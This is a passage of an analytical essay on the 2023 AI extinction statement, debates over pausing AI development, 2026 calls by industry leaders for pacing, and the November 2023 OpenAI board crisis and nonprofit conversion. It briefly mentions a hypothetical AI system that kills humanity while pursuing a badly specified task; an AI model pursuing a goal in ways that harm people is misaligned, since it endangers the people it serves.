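The second document is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, had also signed the pause letter.

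A signatory accepts that AI could cause extinction and that the world should treat this about as seriously as it treats nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or duties for AI companies. The Center more or less intended this. It explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

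This is also why company heads could sign it and keep building. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new statement was hardly more nuanced, but it didn't call for a pause. An executive who expects rivals to build dangerous AI regardless can sincerely think the risk is enormous and still want to build it first. The statement is therefore compatible with both the slowdown Samuel wanted and a continued race.

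Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued against that position in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement came out. They wrote that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was some way off, as the three suspected, then the harms AI already causes should come first.

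The dilemma leaves out a danger that is ten years away and takes ten years to prepare for. Hendrycks had something like this in mind when he said that pandemics were not on the public's radar before Covid-19. Lazar and colleagues partly agree, since they also want precautions against risks that have not yet appeared, but they would start with institutions that deal with present harms and can take on new ones later.

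Their argument about power is harder to answer. They wrote that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. The executives who signed were best placed to do that with AI, and they had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position. This is a good reason to distrust rules that companies write for themselves, but it casts less doubt on the danger itself, because many other signatories were academics with no AI product to protect, and Hinton had left Google before he signed.

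Later in 2023, Samuel wrote about a poll on smarter-than-human AI. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2023), she said that Americans "increasingly distrust tech executives" and were questioning whether the potential benefits of artificial general intelligence justified its costs. Lazar and colleagues had raised much the same question of public consent when they asked whether any democratic majority wanted such systems. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), Dylan Matthews, also of Future Perfect, called the potential for harm the main similarity between nuclear technology and AI. The Center's nuclear comparison had mentioned only war, but Matthews added that fission had at first looked like "a double-edged sword" and that AI also held a lot of promise.

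### Hype, distraction and the cost of waiting

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the list of names on the extinction statement "a wall of shame", according to PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. She wanted people to worry about the harm corporations were already doing. Her colleague Ryan Calo, a law professor, accepted that many signatories were sincere, but thought their time and money would do more good spent on privacy, bias and the effects of AI on workers and the environment. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". FLI had cited a paper by Bender and Timnit Gebru on the dangers of large language models as the first piece of evidence in the pause letter.

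A desire to hype AI may well explain why some executives signed, but that charge doesn't fit the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, who had little to sell and mostly worried about the same present harms as Bender. FLI answered the charge of distraction by saying that the two kinds of risk are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and listing the regulation of existing AI it had supported.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. This counts strongly against the idea that ordinary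 readers have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. But Calo's complaint was about money and attention among people who fund research and make policy, and an experiment with headlines can't settle that.

Other critics thought the United States would lose too much by pausing. The Center for Data Innovation warned that the country would be "allowing China to gain an advantage", and its director, Daniel Castro, said the signatories had no evidence that AI posed an unprecedented existential risk. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* lists Google among the group's backers. But if Piper was right that the pause would have held back only OpenAI, Google stood to gain from it, so the funding doesn't easily explain the opposition. FLI replied that six months is too short for a rival to catch up. That is reasonable for one pause but not for the repeated pauses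 that Piper and Cotra wanted, because the lost months would add up.

Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, argued that people advance through trial and error and would do so with AI as well. But Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that although developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, with AI there may be a future "where you only have one shot at getting something right". If he is right, developers have to stop before that point, but his argument doesn't show that they had reached it with GPT-4. One commenter on Piper's post doubted that many people expected GPT-5 to threaten human existence.

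Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made the most sweeping case for speed in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, and that AI could give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is not alive and has no such motives. The atom-counting system in Samuel's article needs no motive to kill humanity, only a badly specified task, so his objection misses Future Perfect's argument. His point about benefits is better, and Samuel had said little about it. But it is a much stronger objection to a slowdown lasting decades than to FLI's pause, which would have delayed new models by a few months and left GPT-4 on the market.

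### From the ignored pause to the calls of 2026

No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that none of them could stop alone. He had not expected them to stop. If the signatories mainly wanted attention, as the interviews suggest, the letter was fairly successful.

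In October 2025 FLI instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The ban would last until those conditions were met, which avoids Piper's complaint that six months was too small but makes its end hard to predict. More than 134,000 people have signed. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the 2,000 American adults in a survey FLI released alongside the call wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI.

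By 2026 people inside the companies were asking for restraint. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, as Axios reported. The executives wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, because they didn't think any company could safely slow down alone. Three years earlier, Tegmark had said they ignored his letter for the same reason.

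The companies soon found that even talking about a joint slowdown carried a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The 2023 letter had called for a voluntary pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback. Judging by the lawsuit, a moratorium may be the safer route for the companies, since a firm that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

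Amodei proposed such a law in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan is closer to Piper's audits than to FLI's letter. The wait would be shorter than six months but would recur with each big advance.

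David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Lazar and colleagues had said something similar about the executives in 2023. The charge is more plausible for the assessments and resident evaluators, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a small competitor can. It is less so for the waiting period, which would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Each waiting period would give competitors outside the reach of American law two or three months to catch up, so the stronger objection to it is the one Piper raised against the original pause.

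## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The executives who called for restraint in 2026 said that no company could safely slow down alone, and Piper had argued much the same in February 2023. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday that November, many people thought the company was trying to do so. By the following Wednesday, the board had agreed to take him back.

### A board that did not answer to investors

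OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization. By 2019 its leaders had decided that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, far more than they could raise as a charity. They set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. Piper's *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, published by Future Perfect in the autumn of 2024, describes how this structure was meant to protect the mission. OpenAI capped most investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return no more than $100 million, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Its website advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the company's duty to its mission came before profit.

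Directors with no shareholders to please could in principle do what Piper had said managers under competition would not. They could hold back a product, let a rival get ahead, or use the charter clause about helping a safer competitor. They could also replace the chief executive. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023, a remark Wired quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

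Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner of Georgetown University, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The board oversaw a company that depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and whose employees expected to sell millions of dollars' worth of stock.

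### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday 16 November one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman asking him to join a video call the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). On Friday the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Microsoft learned the news about a minute before the public. Brockman lost his board seat and quit the company in protest.

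By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* reported that more than 500 employees were threatening to follow them. Soon more than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, had made the threat, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because the staff could leave together and carry on the same work with the same investor.

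At about 1 a.m. Eastern time on 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, The Drum (2023) reported. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point. The new directors promised an investigation.

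Piper later wrote that Sutskever's change of mind put the directors who had fired Altman in the minority. That seems to be a mistake, because Altman and Brockman no longer had votes and the other three directors still outnumbered Sutskever. They had the legal power to keep Altman out, but OpenAI might have lost nearly all its staff if they had.

### Blaming caution, effective altruism or money

Many journalists described the crisis as a fight between caution and speed. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) contrasted Toner's wish to go slowly with Altman's efforts to raise money, and concluded that those who wanted to accelerate appeared to have won. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought The Atlantic's reporting from inside the company strongly supported this interpretation.

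Others saw a failure of effective altruism. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared Altman's fall to Sam Bankman-Fried's a year earlier. Jayakumar (2023), in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, reproduces the Wall Street Journal's summary, which presented the firing as evidence of the movement's influence and its view that AI development must slow down. This reading had some basis, since Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement, as the forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* noted on the day of the firing. But two of the six directors could not remove Altman on their own, so their beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

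Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed money and described the nonprofit as "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, defended the board's decision but not the people who carried it out.

Piper divided the blame more evenly in her 2024 article. She wrote that Altman had a habit of "being all things to all people", even when that meant being less than truthful. She called the board's execution "shockingly clumsy" and its explanation disastrously thin. But she blamed most of the trouble on poor foresight, because OpenAI's founders had not understood in 2019 how little a governance document would matter once employees had millions of dollars, and investors billions, at stake. She also thought nonprofit directors had too little access to the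 company, and too little real power, to change its direction.

In February 2023 she had described careful researchers working for managers who felt pressure to rush. But in November the researchers themselves sided with the chief executive, and many of them stood to lose a great deal if he stayed away. Their letter doesn't show that they opposed caution, because the board had asked them to accept the loss of a popular leader without explanation, not to choose between safety and their stock. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* concluded that their silence doomed the directors.

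### Whether the board was trying to slow AI

Some of what the directors did fits the theory that they wanted to slow AI down. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that Altman considered too critical of OpenAI and too favorable to Anthropic, and he tried to get her off the board. Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, had said publicly that he favored slowing AI development. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

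Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A merger would have removed one competitor from the race, but the talks were extremely brief. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive director, but she disputes his memory of the talks. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not set up the call with Anthropic and that the other directors had not favored a merger.

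Everything except the paper came after the board had decided to dismiss Altman. Toner's remark shows that she ranked the mission above the company, as the charter required, but it does little to explain why she had voted to fire him. When Shear took over, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Most of the direct evidence about why the board fired Altman concerns his honesty. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the trial in 2026, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his candor and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*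 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman rejected such descriptions of him.

Sutskever's testimony is harder to reconcile with a campaign to slow AI. At the independent directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He wanted Altman dismissed and had been considering it for at least a year. The journalist Keach Hagey, whose book is summarized in part in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for the right board. Sutskever agreed, and said he meant a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". CJR had named him and Toner as two of the strongest advocates of a cautious approach. Yet he thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point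 he supported removing her.

His memo was also weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He said the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati has now testified herself that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

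*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff…* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked if she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Skipping such a review to save time is the kind of shortcut Piper had expected a race to produce. But Murati described her criticism as "completely management related", according to Techyes, and Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

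The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the old board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors overseeing the review had joined under the deal that brought Altman back. The summary's account of the motive is still credible because it agrees with what Toner said, and she had good reason to dispute it if it was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, concluded in *OpenAI 12 Battle of the Board Redux* that Altman had deserved to lose his job. He also bases his case on dishonesty, chiefly on Altman having misled directors about one another's views to force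 one of them out.

The board probably fired Altman to keep its ability to oversee him, not to slow AI down. It would have needed that oversight for any later decision to slow down, since directors who learn about a product from Twitter can't decide whether to delay it. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

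That makes the crisis an imperfect test of self-restraint. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had explained itself, or if it had halted one dangerous training run and kept its chief executive. But a real slowdown would also have threatened the value of employees' shares, and Microsoft could have made them the same offer. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has long warned of existential risk from AI, told Wired, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Altman later said on a podcast that the board's legal power to fire him had not quite worked "in practice", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

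### Toner's two roles in Samuel's article

Eight months before the firing, Samuel quoted Toner arguing against the idea of an AI race with China but identified her only as a Georgetown researcher. Readers would have benefited from knowing that Toner also sat on the board of OpenAI, which was setting the pace of AI development. They could have considered that role when weighing her opinion, and they would have learned that someone with doubts about racing had a vote at the company.

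The omission is not evidence that anyone hid the connection. Toner's seat was public knowledge, and Samuel had asked her about China, which was her field at Georgetown. Nor was Toner defending OpenAI's interests, since companies often use the fear of China to argue against slowing down. Her statement in March that AI was not a race was also independent of her vote in November to remove a chief executive she did not trust, so the quotation should not be read as an early sign of the firing.

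### What became of the nonprofit

After the crisis, investors pressed OpenAI to become a more ordinary company. Piper's 2024 article explained that it could not simply declare itself one. A charity may sell what it owns, but it must get a fair price and spend the money on its mission. (Vox Media had by then signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which Piper disclosed.)

She listed three things the nonprofit could sell: its intellectual property, its control of the company, and its right to all profits above the investors' cap. The Information had reported that the nonprofit would receive at least a 25 percent stake, worth about $37 billion. Some experts suspected that this covered only the intellectual property. Control often adds about 40 percent to the value of shares, which alone would raise the $37 billion to about $52 billion. The right to profits above the cap was the hardest to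 value, because it would probably be worth nothing unless OpenAI transformed the economy, in which case it might be worth trillions. Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with most of the shares, worth at least $80 billion.

Musk called the plan a bait and switch. Piper disagreed, partly because she had reported on OpenAI for six years and believed its founders had been sincere. She also thought that a very rich foundation might do more good than a board with "power on paper and none in practice". But she said the charge would be fair if the nonprofit got only a quarter of the company when, by careful estimates, it was entitled to most of the value.

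OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawsuit went to trial the next spring. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. The jury did not decide that question because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

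At the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so the nonprofit's $200 billion stake was a little under a quarter of the company. That is far more money than anyone Piper quoted had asked for, but the company's growth had also enriched every other owner, and Piper had told readers to watch the nonprofit's share. By that measure, the deal looks like the one she warned about. She had also been sure that the nonprofit would give up control, but it kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors can still fire the chief executive, but only if employees and investors allow it.
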